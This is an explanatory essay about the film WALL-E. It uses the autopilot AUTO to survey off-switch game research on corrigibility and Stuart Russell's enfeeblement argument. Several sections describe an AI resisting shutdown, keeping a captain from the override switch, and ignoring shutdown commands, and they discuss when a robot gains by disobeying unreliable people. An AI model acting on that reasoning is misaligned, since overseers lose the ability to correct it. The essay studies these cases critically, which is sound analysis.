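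AUTO does none of this arithmetic under a fixed order. If it scores any return as a disaster, then returning is equally bad before and after the plant is found. By that scoring, a captain who is free to choose can only do harm, so it makes sense to lock him in his cabin.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove the general version. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, where doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can act without asking, which is worth the average of U, written E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is U or 0, whichever is larger. On average, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

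Deferring is worth at least max(E[U], 0), the best the robot can do alone. In every case the larger of U and 0 is at least as big as either one, so its average is at least as big as E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, deferring is strictly better. In the example, deferring is worth 90, and the best AUTO could do without asking is 0.

The robot lets the person press the switch because a press would be evidence that its action was a mistake, so it doesn't need a separate rule telling it to respect the switch. This requires the robot to be unsure what is best for the person and to treat the person's choice as evidence about that. If it sees a hand on the switch as a random event, unconnected with whether the action is good, it has no reason to wait. If it is certain of U, the person can't tell it anything new, and any chance that they will make a mistake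 is a reason to keep them away from the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to an agent treating its goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference with no corrective value, which closely describes AUTO.

### If the captain might be wrong

The result depends on the person in charge knowing what they are doing, and McCrea, who has just tried to talk to a book, may not. Suppose he judges correctly with probability q, whichever kind of Earth it is. Leaving the decision to him is then worth 90.1q - 99.1(1 - q). At q = 0.9, that is about 71. At q = 0.5, when his judgment is no better than chance, it is about -4.5, and AUTO would do better to stay in space without asking him. Leaving the decision to him is better than staying only if q is above about 0.52.

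That isn't much to ask of a captain, but the accuracy required depends heavily on the stakes. If a mistaken return were ten times as harmful, he would have to be right about 92 percent of the time. The required accuracy also depends on how sure the machine already is, which would change in the same invented example if a second probe independently found a plant.

| What the probes have found | Chance Earth is habitable | Value of returning at once | Value of leaving it to a perfect captain | How often the captain must be right for deferring to pay |
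|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | -989 | +1 | 99.9% |
| One plant | 90% | -9 | +90 | 52% |
| Two plants | 99.99% | +99.9 | +100 | 99.9% |

An open-minded autopilot would get the passengers home, but it wouldn't always let them decide. If it had seen no plants, it would be nearly sure that going home was fatal and would defer only to a captain who almost never made mistakes. After seeing two, it would be nearly sure that going home was right, and it would take the passengers back even if any ordinary captain objected.

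Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew about this problem. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, in which it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they work out the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ² E[π′] - |μ| Pr(C).

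The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow the real value of the action. Here π is the chance that the person allows the action, and π′ is how fast that chance rises as the action gets better. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose from having its best guess overruled (C) if the overruling were random. When Δ is negative, the robot should go ahead or switch itself off without asking.

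Later work relaxes some of the assumptions about people, but the problem remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models the person as having limited powers of reasoning, and confirms that the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. That uncertainty may not be enough, because the machine may still decide that the person is too unreliable to ask.

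Enfeeblement like the passengers' can lead to disobedience like AUTO's, although either could exist without the other. Enfeeblement makes people worse judges, so a machine that defers to them because they judge well has less reason to defer. If it then makes more of their decisions, they get less practice and may become even worse judges. Even without an order like A113, a machine that sincerely wanted what was best for the passengers could end up running their lives this way.

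Only some kinds of weakness matter here, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the toddler argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. McCrea's weak legs are likewise no reason for AUTO to ignore him, but his knowing almost nothing about the planet he wants to land on does count against him.

An autopilot with the right goal would have a strong reason to teach the captain. In the example, raising his accuracy from 50 to 90 percent raises the value of deferring to him from below zero to 71. AUTO instead switched off his screen while he was studying the Earth. An autopilot could also send more probes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model has no such option because the person is the robot's only source of information, which they list as a limitation. A robot that could learn elsewhere might disable the switch first, find out what it needed to know,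 and then decide for itself.

### When the machine has the wrong picture of people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a blindly obedient robot with one that treats each order as a clue to what the person wants and then acts on its best estimate. An ideal robot of the second kind obeys every order from a perfectly rational person, but does better by sometimes disobeying a person who makes mistakes. In the long run, the worse the person's judgment, the more the robot gains from disobeying. It also learns more slowly from a person with poor judgment, because their orders are poorer clues.

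That favors machines that overrule people like the passengers, but only if the machine's model of what people care about is roughly right. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions for a person who cared about several features of each. When its model left out some of those features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. When its model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still learned to do well eventually. They concluded that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

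McCrea's argument with AUTO can be read as a case of missing features. AUTO offers him survival, and he says he wants to live. If a machine's model of people includes only survival, no set of preferences would make returning to a ruined planet the right choice, so the order looks like a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest checking for missing features by having the robot obey every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and compare each one with what its own model would have chosen. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying. AUTO's trial period lasted 700 years, but the captains gave only routine orders, so AUTO would have learned very little from the comparison.

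"Err on the side of obedience" is still awkward advice for the Axiom, because AUTO already obeys blindly, but it obeys the wrong person. The robot in the paper has one owner and follows that owner's latest order. AUTO has two owners, and the one it puts first can no longer give orders.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes a stronger case about wrong models. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, describes a machine that tries to maximize a reward only the person knows. In Carey's example, there is a one in ten chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the machine scores a terrible outcome as a wonderful one. The person loses 50 points in half of those cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 points over all cases, while the most anyone can gain is 2. Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help.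 The faulty machine may be quite uncertain about other things, but it has no doubt about the mistaken score, so it is sure that carrying on is better and ignores the command.

Carey then has the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down when told to, regardless of its own assessment. The person can now gain 0.9 points on average, but the gain disappears again if the machine finds a way to avoid the situation in which anyone can give the command. He argues for safety measures that depend on one small, checked component working properly, because otherwise the programmers have to get the machine's whole model of human values right.

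Even a machine without errors of this kind might not defer to people. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons. The machine might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. The second is a difficulty on the Axiom, where people who have never seen the Earth would have trouble saying whether they wanted to live there.

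Watching the passengers wouldn't settle what they wanted either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a machine which reads people's actions naively can remain unsure of their goal however rational they are, because the same action may be best under two different goals. A passenger who likes life in a chair stays in it, and so does one who would love to go home but thinks it impossible. AUTO could therefore have watched them sit for seven centuries and learned almost nothing about which kind it was carrying. McCrea's outburst was far more informative, because a contented man would have had no reason to make it.

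### When the machine knows more

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but still assumes that the person is perfectly rational and shares the machine's goals. Even then, the machine sometimes does best by acting without asking the person first.

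In one example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. Code that matches earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5 points, while old code on the new system merely fails and loses 1. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, she does best by saying yes only when she has the new system, for an average of 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the assistant knows that old code can't do much damage, whereas she can't tell which kind it is asking about.

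Two general results bear on the Axiom. A machine can always defer to a person without doing worse if the person already knows everything it has observed, and it never needs to defer if it already knows everything the person has observed. The second result applies to what AUTO and McCrea know about Earth. AUTO has scanned the probe and watched both of Forthright's recordings, and the captain learns of each only when a machine shows it to him. If facts about Earth were all that mattered, even an autopilot that wanted exactly what McCrea wanted could ignore him. But McCrea knows what he cares about, which AUTO doesn't.

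Garber and colleagues also find that if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, deferring every time is again as good as anything else it could do. AUTO could have handed McCrea the plant on the first morning and played him the message. Telling him only part of what it knew would be less reliable, because a limited channel for messages can make a machine defer less. Giving the person better information of their own can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, the assistant asks about everything when the woman knows only roughly which system she has, but stops asking about one kind of code once she knows exactly.

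These results assume that the person and the machine want the same thing. McCrea and AUTO don't, so more information wouldn't have made AUTO defer. But information does affect whether people should accept a refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues grant that a machine may sometimes be right to disobey, but machines are also sometimes wrong, and operators shouldn't accept every refusal. Operators need to know the machine's reasons to tell which refusals to accept. McCrea had to order AUTO to give its reasons, and once he had them he could see that they were out of date.

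### The switch on the column

McCrea finally stops AUTO with a switch marked for manual control. The switch is much like Carey's hard-coded shutdown in that it doesn't depend on AUTO being uncertain or agreeing with McCrea. AUTO's attempts to keep McCrea away from the switch are the kind of evasion Carey warns about.

Surprisingly, the switch still works. The blog post calls it fortunate that AUTO hadn't already disabled it, since AUTO had 700 years to do so. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a machine far more capable than people would accept correction only if it valued doing so, if its design made evasion impossible, or if it wasn't capable of evasion after all. The paper leaves open whether such a machine might also decide to accept correction because keeping people's trust is useful. AUTO doesn't fit any of these well. It plainly doesn't value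 correction, and a machine that can run a city-sized ship could presumably have had a robot remove a switch. Perhaps it never planned that far ahead because no captain before McCrea had given it reason to. The switch may also still work only because Pixar needed a way to end the film.

Leaving the override switch alone had been safe enough. A hard override works only if somebody knows about it, has a reason to use it and can reach it, and no captain in a hoverchair could have reached this switch.

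## What does Stuart Russell use the film to argue?

Stuart Russell helped devise the off-switch game, and much of his work is about how to avoid building a machine like AUTO, but he uses the passengers in *WALL-E* to illustrate a different problem. He thinks that even if AI researchers learned to build machines that are safe and do what people want, people might stop learning how to do anything themselves.

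He makes this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on AI for general readers. Most of the book is about the danger of giving machines fixed objectives and his proposal for avoiding it. In the last chapter, "Problem Solved?", he supposes that the proposal works and considers what could still go wrong. Criminals or hostile governments might build dangerous systems anyway. If people survive that, they may become "gradually enfeebled" as they hand over more and more of their knowledge and skills to machines. He compares such people to passengers on an endless cruise crewed by machines, "exactly as envisaged in the film WALL-E".

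"Exactly" is a little strong. The Axiom's cruise does end, and it lasted seven centuries because Buy n Large secretly forbade the ship to return. In Russell's version, no such order is needed. People start relying on machines a few at a time because the service is good, and eventually nobody remembers how to do without it.

Russell doesn't mention AUTO in his remarks about the film, but parts of *Human Compatible* describe it well. He writes that a machine with a fixed objective is safe only if the objective is complete and correct or if people can easily reset the machine. AUTO's objective was neither complete nor correct, and its reset switch was out of the captain's reach. Russell also wants machines to follow the preferences of people alive now, not those of "machine designers who may be long dead". By that standard, AUTO should not have been following Shelby Forthright's orders in 2805.

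He also keeps the two subjects apart in conversation. In an interview with the World Economic Forum, he illustrated fixed objectives with the example of a machine that is told to stop the oceans from becoming acidic and does so through a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. He brought up *WALL-E* much later, when discussing what people would do with their free time.

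### From Forster to Pixar

Russell used an older story to make the point before he wrote the book. In November 2016, he appeared on the podcast of Sam Harris (2016), a writer on philosophy and neuroscience, and the episode's page lists one story they discussed, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). In *Human Compatible*, he summarizes Forster's story first and discusses *WALL-E* a page later.

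Russell returned to the subject in two podcast interviews in 2020. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, from 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on socially useful careers, he called a human race without purpose a disaster and listed it alongside nuclear war and climate change. In Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that nobody wants a future of "idle enfeeblement" in which people become couch potatoes for the rest of time.

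Russell gave the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series, in 2021. The third, BBC Radio 4's *AI in the economy* (2021), was about what people would do if machines did most of their work. In an interview with the World Economic Forum soon afterwards, he said that one could see *WALL-E* as "a modern version of The Machine Stops". The World Economic Forum (2022) released a video version of the interview that June.

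At a meeting in Dubai in the early 2020s, Russell asked whether AI would leave us in "the Wall E world where everyone is incapable of everything", even if researchers had fixed all the safety problems, according to Zawya. In a 2023 interview with CNN, he said that people might lose "the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything", which he called another form of catastrophe.

Russell described the film at more length in The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (December 2025). The host, Steven Bartlett, had tried to imagine a pleasant life without work, filled with entertainment, retreats and long conversations. Russell said it sounded a bit like a cruise ship. He then described the film's passengers as "huge obese babies" in onesies, who have become enfeebled because there is no purpose in being able to do anything. Andrew Stanton did mean the passengers to be babies,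 but he said he had tried to keep obesity out of the film.

### When the machine breaks down

In "The Machine Stops", people live underground, each alone in a small room. The Machine, a system that covers the whole Earth, brings them food, air, music and medicine at the press of a button. They talk to one another through screens and dislike meeting in person. Vashti lectures on music from her armchair. Her grown son, Kuno, lives on the other side of the world. He strengthens his legs by walking up and down outside his room, then climbs to the surface without permission and sees the hills of Wessex before the Machine drags him back.

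Over the following years, people come to worship the Machine, and fewer of them understand how it works, until nobody understands the whole of it. The music develops faults and the bathwater stinks. People complain to a committee, then get used to the problems. When the Machine stops, the people underground die, including Vashti and Kuno.

Russell enjoys Forster's predictions, which he says include the internet, video calls, iPads and online courses. But he focuses mainly on the loss of engineering knowledge in the story. In his summary, people recite what amount to incantations over a machine they can no longer repair.

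*WALL-E* has nothing like this. The Axiom's service never fails, so the passengers never find out how their ignorance could harm them. A viewer could reasonably ask why it matters if people forget how to run a ship that runs itself, and Forster's answer is that one day the ship may stop. Forster's ending makes Russell's argument more frightening, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Russell thinks living with so little knowledge or purpose would be a disaster even if the machines worked forever.

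Life under Forster's Machine is also crueler than life aboard the Axiom. Officials kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, and they punish people by putting them out on the surface. Nobody aboard the Axiom stops John or Mary from learning, so the film is closer to Russell's worry, which is about people who could learn but don't bother.

### How the teaching might stop

Russell starts from the fact that people are born without the knowledge that keeps them alive. Somebody has to teach each generation to grow food, treat infections and keep the water clean. If one generation didn't learn these things, it couldn't teach them to the next.

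A book can preserve the instructions for running a power station for centuries, but it can't carry them out. Somebody still has to understand them, and usually has to practice under a person who already knows how. Captain McCrea's attempt to talk to the paper manual is a joke about this, and a natural mistake for a man who has spent his life among machines that can act on the information they store.

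Russell argues that a sufficiently capable AI system can both store the instructions for running a power station and carry them out. For the first time, a body of knowledge could stay in use without any person knowing it.

This part is a forecast, and Russell has been more cautious about the date than many of his colleagues. He told the World Economic Forum that the median expert expected general-purpose AI, able to match people at any intellectual task, around 2045, and that he thought it would take longer. In the 2025 interview, he called general-purpose AI virtually certain in the coming decades unless a nuclear war intervened or people decided against it, but he still expected it to take longer than the five years or so that several heads of AI companies were predicting. The argument applies to each skill separately, as soon as machines can exercise that skill reliably without anyone's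 help, so it doesn't depend on a single date.

Russell then claims that people have put so much effort into learning mainly because they had to. He told 80,000 Hours that rewards such as school grades and Sweden's Nobel Prizes exist mostly because competence was useful, rather than because people value knowledge for its own sake. Once competence is no longer useful, he said, the whole system of rewards might "decay very rapidly". People would then stop learning, and the chain of teaching would break.

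He adds that nobody has to want this outcome. In the book, he calls it a tragedy of the commons, in which people each do what is sensible for themselves and together ruin something they all need. Suppose, as an invented example, that machines run a town of 10,000 people, and that learning how one part of the town works takes 1,000 hours. Each person who learns makes everybody a little safer if the machines fail, and each resident values that extra safety at half an hour of their time. Anyone who learns therefore gives up 1,000 hours for a benefit worth half an hour to them. Nobody gains by going first, even though if all 10,000 learned, each would get 5,000 hours' worth of safety for 1,000 hours of study.

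A real town wouldn't need 10,000 engineers, though. Once a few hundred people could run the waterworks, training another would add very little, and the town could pay those few hundred to stay in practice, as it pays firefighters to be ready for fires. Modern cities already work even though nobody in them knows how to run more than a small part of the city.

Paying a few experts would keep the chain of teaching intact, but it would leave everyone else as passive as the Axiom's passengers. Russell wants to prevent that too. He told 80,000 Hours that he feared a future in which the vast majority of people had very little autonomy, awareness or knowledge. This is a different problem from a civilization forgetting how to run itself, and it is harder to solve because no one can be competent on someone else's behalf. Russell tends to treat the two as one problem. They are easy to conflate in the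 film because the passengers have both problems and the captain is no better off.

### A trillion years of lessons

Russell likes to put a number on what people would lose. He writes that more than 100 billion people have lived on Earth and that they have spent on the order of a trillion person-years learning and teaching. This works out as

100 billion people × 10 years each = 1 trillion person-years.

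Ten years is a plausible average, though it looks generous for the distant past, when a large share of children died before they grew up. If half of all the people who ever lived died too young to learn much, the other half would have to average 20 years. That isn't absurd if it includes the time they spent as children learning to hunt, cook or farm beside their parents, and later teaching their own children. Even if the true average were only five years, the total would still be half a trillion years, which is close enough for a rough estimate.

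He also told the World Economic Forum that the chain of teaching goes back tens of thousands of generations. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, which is about 12,000 generations of 25 years, so he was either including earlier kinds of human or rounding up.

The problem with the trillion-year figure is that it measures effort, most of which was repetition. Billions of children have learned to light a fire, and each had to start from nothing. In the book, Russell says that if the chain broke, a trillion years of learning "would, in a real sense, be lost". People would lose the knowledge, but the machines would still hold the results. Otherwise people would have had no reason to stop learning.

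Starting again would therefore take far less than a trillion person-years. At the same ten years each, the eight billion people alive today have put in about 80 billion person-years, or 8 percent of the total. Teaching the same things to as many new people would take about another 80 billion, which the world already puts in for every generation. McCrea starts in one evening by asking the ship's computer to define words.

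So the figure is a good measure of how long people have kept the chain going, but we can't infer much from it about how hard the chain would be to repair. Russell says the process would be very hard to reverse once the practical incentive had gone, but he doesn't explain why in detail. In Forster's story, reversing it is impossible because the knowledge is lost along with the Machine. If the machines kept working and would teach people, the main obstacle would be that nobody wanted to learn.

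### Would people stay curious?

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, doubted that people would stop wanting to learn, because many already study things out of curiosity that are of no use in their jobs. He also suggested that AI systems could design very entertaining ways for people to learn what they needed to know to guide the machines sensibly.

Russell answered that how curious people are depends on the society they live in. He gave the example of children who grow up in the wild, supposedly raised by wolves. Those who survive don't talk, let alone write poetry or try to learn more physics. He concluded that there is nothing natural about scientific curiosity, which took thousands of years of culture to develop.

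Wild children are poor evidence for this. They have no language or human company, so it would be surprising if they did physics. They show that people need other people to become curious about physics, but not that they also need a practical reason. People who grew up in an educated society without having to earn a living would be a closer comparison. Charles Darwin, who lived on family money, spent eight years studying barnacles, though many other gentlemen with private incomes spent their time on cards and horses.

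Russell could accept both examples. Darwin's friends and family admired learning, and they lived in a country that had practical uses for it. Russell worries that some generations after those uses disappear, there may be no one left who admires learning. No society has yet been in that position, so neither he nor Wiblin can cite a clear test case.

Wiblin then raised a different objection. He expected people to hand over nearly everything to AI within a couple of generations because the practical benefits would be so large. As the systems improved, human supervisors would have less and less to add. People then wouldn't need to go to school, and could throw parties or do whatever they found most fulfilling.

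Russell replied that what people find fulfilling also depends on their culture. He mentioned that the Incas dragged thorned ropes across their tongues, which didn't sound very fulfilling to him. He was probably thinking of the Maya, whose carvings show a queen doing this. He also cited *Never Let Me Go*, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel about a society that raises clones to supply organs. The clones know their fate and accept it. Russell finds this the saddest part of the book and takes it as a warning that people can adapt to almost anything.

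This is a better argument than the one about wolves. If people can learn to find nearly any life normal, it's no comfort that they will be doing whatever they find most fulfilling, because a passenger on the Axiom could say the same. But the argument also weakens Russell's prediction, because if culture can lead people to pull thorns through their tongues, it can presumably lead them to learn algebra they don't need.

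"The Machine Stops" suggests a problem with Wiblin's idea of making education entertaining. Forster's people love lectures and attend them all day by screen, and Vashti is happiest when she has picked up a new idea. One of the most admired lecturers warns the audience to beware of first-hand ideas, and recommends hearing about the French Revolution from someone who heard about it from someone else. None of this learning helps them when the air supply fails. People might stay curious but about the wrong things, and an AI system that set out to make learning as attractive as possible could easily produce a population like Forster's.

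In the film, the captain's late night with the computer supports Wiblin. McCrea has no practical use for the word "dancing", and nobody has ever rewarded him for knowing anything. A clump of dirt is enough to start him asking questions. But seven hundred years passed before a captain came across any dirt, and until then McCrea and the captains before him had apparently never thought to ask the computer what Earth was like.

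In the 2025 interview, Bartlett said that comfortable people now run marathons for fun. Russell agreed, adding that they also learn to cook complicated meals they could have had delivered. He said there was real value in being able to do things and in doing them, but he thought a life of hobbies lacked something because all of it is for oneself. People work partly because they like to feel useful to somebody.

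This brings him closer to Stanton than his earlier remarks did. In 2019 Russell used the passengers to represent people who couldn't run their own civilization. By 2025 he was also worried that nobody would need them, which would be a problem even if they knew how to run it.

### Why a helpful machine might not prevent it

Russell's proposal for safe AI ought to rule out a future like the Axiom. He wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences, which they start out uncertain about and learn from what people do. A person's preferences, in his sense, are their ranking of all possible futures, based on everything that matters to them. Most people would give a fairly low rank to a future in which their grandchildren can't stand up or read, so a machine that had learned their preferences wouldn't let it happen.

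In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a philosopher making this objection, and he agrees with it. Well-designed machines would understand that people value their autonomy and competence, and might insist that people stay in control of their own lives. But people are "myopic" and "lazy", he writes, and may overrule the machines. The machines he recommends are supposed to give way when people insist, which protects the passengers from an autopilot like AUTO but not from their own short-sightedness and laziness.

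A second difficulty is that the machine learns from behavior, which can be a poor guide to what people want, as it is when the passengers sit in their chairs. Russell separates what people do from what they prefer. He told Wiblin that people are making much of the Earth uninhabitable by burning fossil fuels, although none of them would choose that result, and that AI systems could help them notice when their actions and preferences differ. For that to work aboard the Axiom, the machine would have to treat seven centuries of requests for chairs as lapses rather than as evidence of what the passengers prefer.

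Machines can also change people's preferences. Russell's usual example is social media. The programs that choose what to show people are designed to get more clicks, and he argues that one way to do this is to make people's clicks more predictable. A machine designed to satisfy preferences can similarly make people want things that are easier to provide. Designers can't just forbid machines to affect what people want, because a useful household robot will do that by being there. For example, a child who has never had to walk anywhere may grow up with no wish to walk.

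Russell's two warnings conflict. To avoid an autopilot that follows a dead man's orders, he says machines should follow the current preferences of living people. But if those people no longer mind that they can't do anything, a machine that follows their preferences has no reason to help them learn. This rule would have fixed AUTO but left the passengers as they were, at least until McCrea decided he wanted to go home.

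People today could try to get around this by ordering machines to make their descendants walk and study, whatever the descendants said. Russell discusses Ulysses, who bound himself in a similar way. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged them to let him go. But he bound only himself, and only until the ship had passed the island. An order that binds people who haven't been born yet, and that they can't cancel, is much more like directive A113.

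### Shoelaces and Sparta

Russell has suggested two kinds of remedy. The first is for machines to refuse some requests. He told both Carroll and Wiblin that AI systems will sometimes have to say no when people ask to have their shoelaces tied. Parents similarly could tie a child's shoes faster and better, but at some point they stop so that the child will learn.

The comparison has an obvious drawback, which Russell points out himself in the book. Parents expect their children to grow up, whereas people might remain the children of much more capable machines forever. He suspects that this won't happen, partly because children can't switch their parents off. (He adds, "Thank goodness!")

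This reassurance has a problem whether or not people can switch the machine off. If they can, they can also replace a machine that won't tie their shoelaces with one that will, and a company that sells machines would have every reason to offer them one. If they can't, they have lost the control that Russell's proposal was meant to preserve. Refusal works best for people who want to be refused, such as someone who has asked a language tutor not to translate. Russell suggests that machines could learn people's "meta-preferences", meaning their preferences about how their own preferences may change. Someone might be happy for travel or debate to change what they want, but not for a comfortable chair to do it. A machine that had learned this could base its refusal on the person's own preferences.

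But he doesn't think better machines will be enough. In the book, he says the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical". People would have to learn to admire autonomy and ability, and to look down on self-indulgence and dependency. He compares this to a modern, cultural version of the military ethos of ancient Sparta.

Sparta is an interesting choice because its citizens didn't have to work. The helots, a subject population, farmed the land for them. The citizens still put their sons through years of brutal training, and they had a strong practical reason to stay fit, since the helots greatly outnumbered them and sometimes revolted. Sparta therefore seems to show that a leisured class can stay formidable for centuries, but only while under threat. By Russell's own account of why people learn things, the Spartans might have let their training lapse if the helots had been content.

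A cultural change on this scale would also mean deliberately changing what people want, all over the world. Russell admits this, calling it "human preference engineering on a global scale", and thinks people might need superintelligent machines to help them do it. Yet at the end of the previous chapter, he warned about the risks of that kind of engineering and advised "extreme caution". He doesn't say how to reconcile these positions, and perhaps no one can, since a society that used machines to make its people more independent would still depend on machines to do it.

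Russell's more practical suggestions are about work and schools. If machines do most of what people now call work, he expects the remaining jobs to be those in which one person helps another directly, because people know from their own experience what it's like to lose a parent or hit a thumb with a hammer. Many of these jobs now pay badly. Parents pay an orthopedic surgeon thousands of dollars to mend a child's leg, but pay a babysitter a few dollars an hour to look after the whole child. He thinks this is because the surgeon can draw on a trillion dollars' worth of research, while nobody really knows how to make another person's life go well. He wants governments to start now on the decades of research needed to find out how.

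In the future Russell arrives at, people would still have something difficult to learn and somebody who needed them to learn it. That would restore the incentive he argues machines will take away. But this depends on people still preferring human company and care when a machine is cheaper and always available. On the Axiom, robots look after the toddlers, and none of the parents seem to mind. Russell told Bartlett about people in England who volunteer in hospices, sitting with patients in their last weeks, and find it extremely rewarding. Since they volunteer, the incentive doesn't have to be money, at least in this case.

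Russell told Wiblin that he was not a professional in this area and had no solution to enfeeblement. He has run workshops that brought economists together with science fiction writers, hoping they could describe a world in which machines did all the work and people still lived well. The writers came up with attractive worlds, and the economists explained why the incentives in them would fail. By December 2025, he had asked hundreds of people to describe such a world that they would want their children to live in, and he said none had managed it.

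In Dubai, Russell had concluded that if people can't describe a future in which they have this technology and are still a vibrant civilization, they have to ask why they are going there. But he answered "Not yet" when Bartlett asked whether he would press a button to stop all progress in AI.

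## How did other writers on AI risk take up the film?

Viganò and Sempreboni, two researchers at King's College London, used the passengers in *WALL-E* to picture a life without work in *Gnirut* (2018), a year before Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* came out. *Gnirut* outlines a new episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series of dark stories about technology. In the episode, a child tells a stranger that he wants to be a pilot, and the adults explain that the law forbids it. Human pilots make mistakes, get sick and sometimes kill themselves, so "They" have reserved the job for machines, along with surgery and judging, for everyone's protection.

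The paper describes how people might get there. For dangerous work, the usual recommendation was two to five people for each robot. Engineers were approaching one person for five robots, and the next step was no people at all. After that the ratio reverses, and AI systems supervise people. Each change is too small to alarm anyone. The researchers then ask what would be left for people to do, and whether they would end up "fat and lazy, although potentially happy" like the humans in *WALL-E*. This is one gloomy possibility among several, and they do not mention the film again.

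They think people are too curious to put up with such a life. They quote the philosopher Emil Cioran, who wrote that only humans can't endure monotony and want "something, anything" to happen. So the child plans to enter the pilot academy by passing as a machine, in a Turing test run backward (hence "Gnirut").

The plot of *Gnirut* has more in common with the film than Viganò and Sempreboni's one remark on *WALL-E* suggests. A passenger bored with virtual golf also wants to do "something", and Captain McCrea has to fight an autopilot for the right to steer. But the machines in *Gnirut* have a better case than AUTO. Viganò and Sempreboni cite *Sully* (2016), about the airliner that landed on the Hudson River. Pilots in a simulator reach an airport if they turn back at once, but crash if they first take 35 seconds to decide. A machine might not have needed the 35 seconds. McCrea can also use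 the plant to show that AUTO's orders are out of date, but the child has no similar evidence against the law.

### Measuring a slow decline

Andrew Critch and David Krueger included enfeeblement in a technical list of risks in 2020, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Their entry on it doesn't mention *WALL-E*, and they had a reason to be wary of films. They write in the preface that the idea of existential risk from AI first became popular as science fiction, and that sensational media reports had put some academics off the subject. They later list this association among the things that could stop people from discussing the risks properly.

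Their claim is also narrower than Russell's. They consider only human extinction and deliberately exclude futures in which people survive without flourishing, so seven centuries aboard the Axiom wouldn't count as a disaster in itself. They worry about enfeeblement because weaker people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. McCrea is in roughly that position, because he commands a ship he doesn't understand and has never seen the orders given to its autopilot.

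Critch and Krueger propose tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health so that somebody would notice a widespread decline. They add that most research on how technology affects health is observational rather than experimental, which makes it hard to say what governments should do.

The Axiom already has a record of this kind in its captains' portraits, which show 700 years of physical decline. Every captain can see them, but nobody treats them as data, and the ship's computer answers "Unchanged" to each item in the captain's status report. A slow decline can easily look like no change. If the average score on a reading test fell by 0.3 percent a year, it would be down 3 percent after ten years, which officials could attribute to a different mix of test-takers. After 700 years it would be down 88 percent. To catch this, people would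 have to keep giving comparable tests for decades, and the people reading the results would be declining too.

People would also have to agree on which losses matter. Critch and Krueger ask for measures that people can collectively accept, but many people would happily give up mental arithmetic, and they couldn't tell from a falling score whether they were right to do so.

### The film as a case study

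In *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)*, Ghaffar (2022) looks at the film as an engineer, comparing the hoverchairs, for instance, with warehouse robots that follow planned routes. Unusually, the paper discusses both the passengers and AUTO. Ghaffar concludes from the passengers that relying too much on technology harms people's minds and bodies. Ghaffar also concludes, from AUTO's refusal to obey the captain, that giving robots full autonomy is dangerous, and recommends first measuring how far people can trust them.

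Ghaffar comes closest to using the film as evidence, citing a study of over-reliance on technology and saying that the film shows the same thing. But screenwriters invented the passengers, so their condition can't confirm a finding about real people. Some of Ghaffar's lessons also don't fit the plot. Ghaffar thinks the film's message is that over-reliance could end human life, yet the passengers have survived for seven centuries, and AUTO promises them survival. Ghaffar also writes that a human takes better precautions than a robot to save other humans, but a human, Shelby Forthright, ordered AUTO to stay in space because that was easier than fixing the Earth.

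Measuring trust might not have helped much. One tool Ghaffar recommends is based partly on a robot's performance, and AUTO had performed excellently until the plant arrived.

### From a definition to the evening news

In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika used the film to illustrate their definition of enfeeblement, one of eight speculative hazards of advanced AI listed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They write that enfeeblement can occur if know-how erodes because people delegate more and more important functions to machines. Humanity then loses the ability to govern itself and becomes completely dependent on machines, "not unlike scenarios in the film WALL-E". The definition would be complete without this comparison. An appendix discusses the same hazard at more length without mentioning the film.

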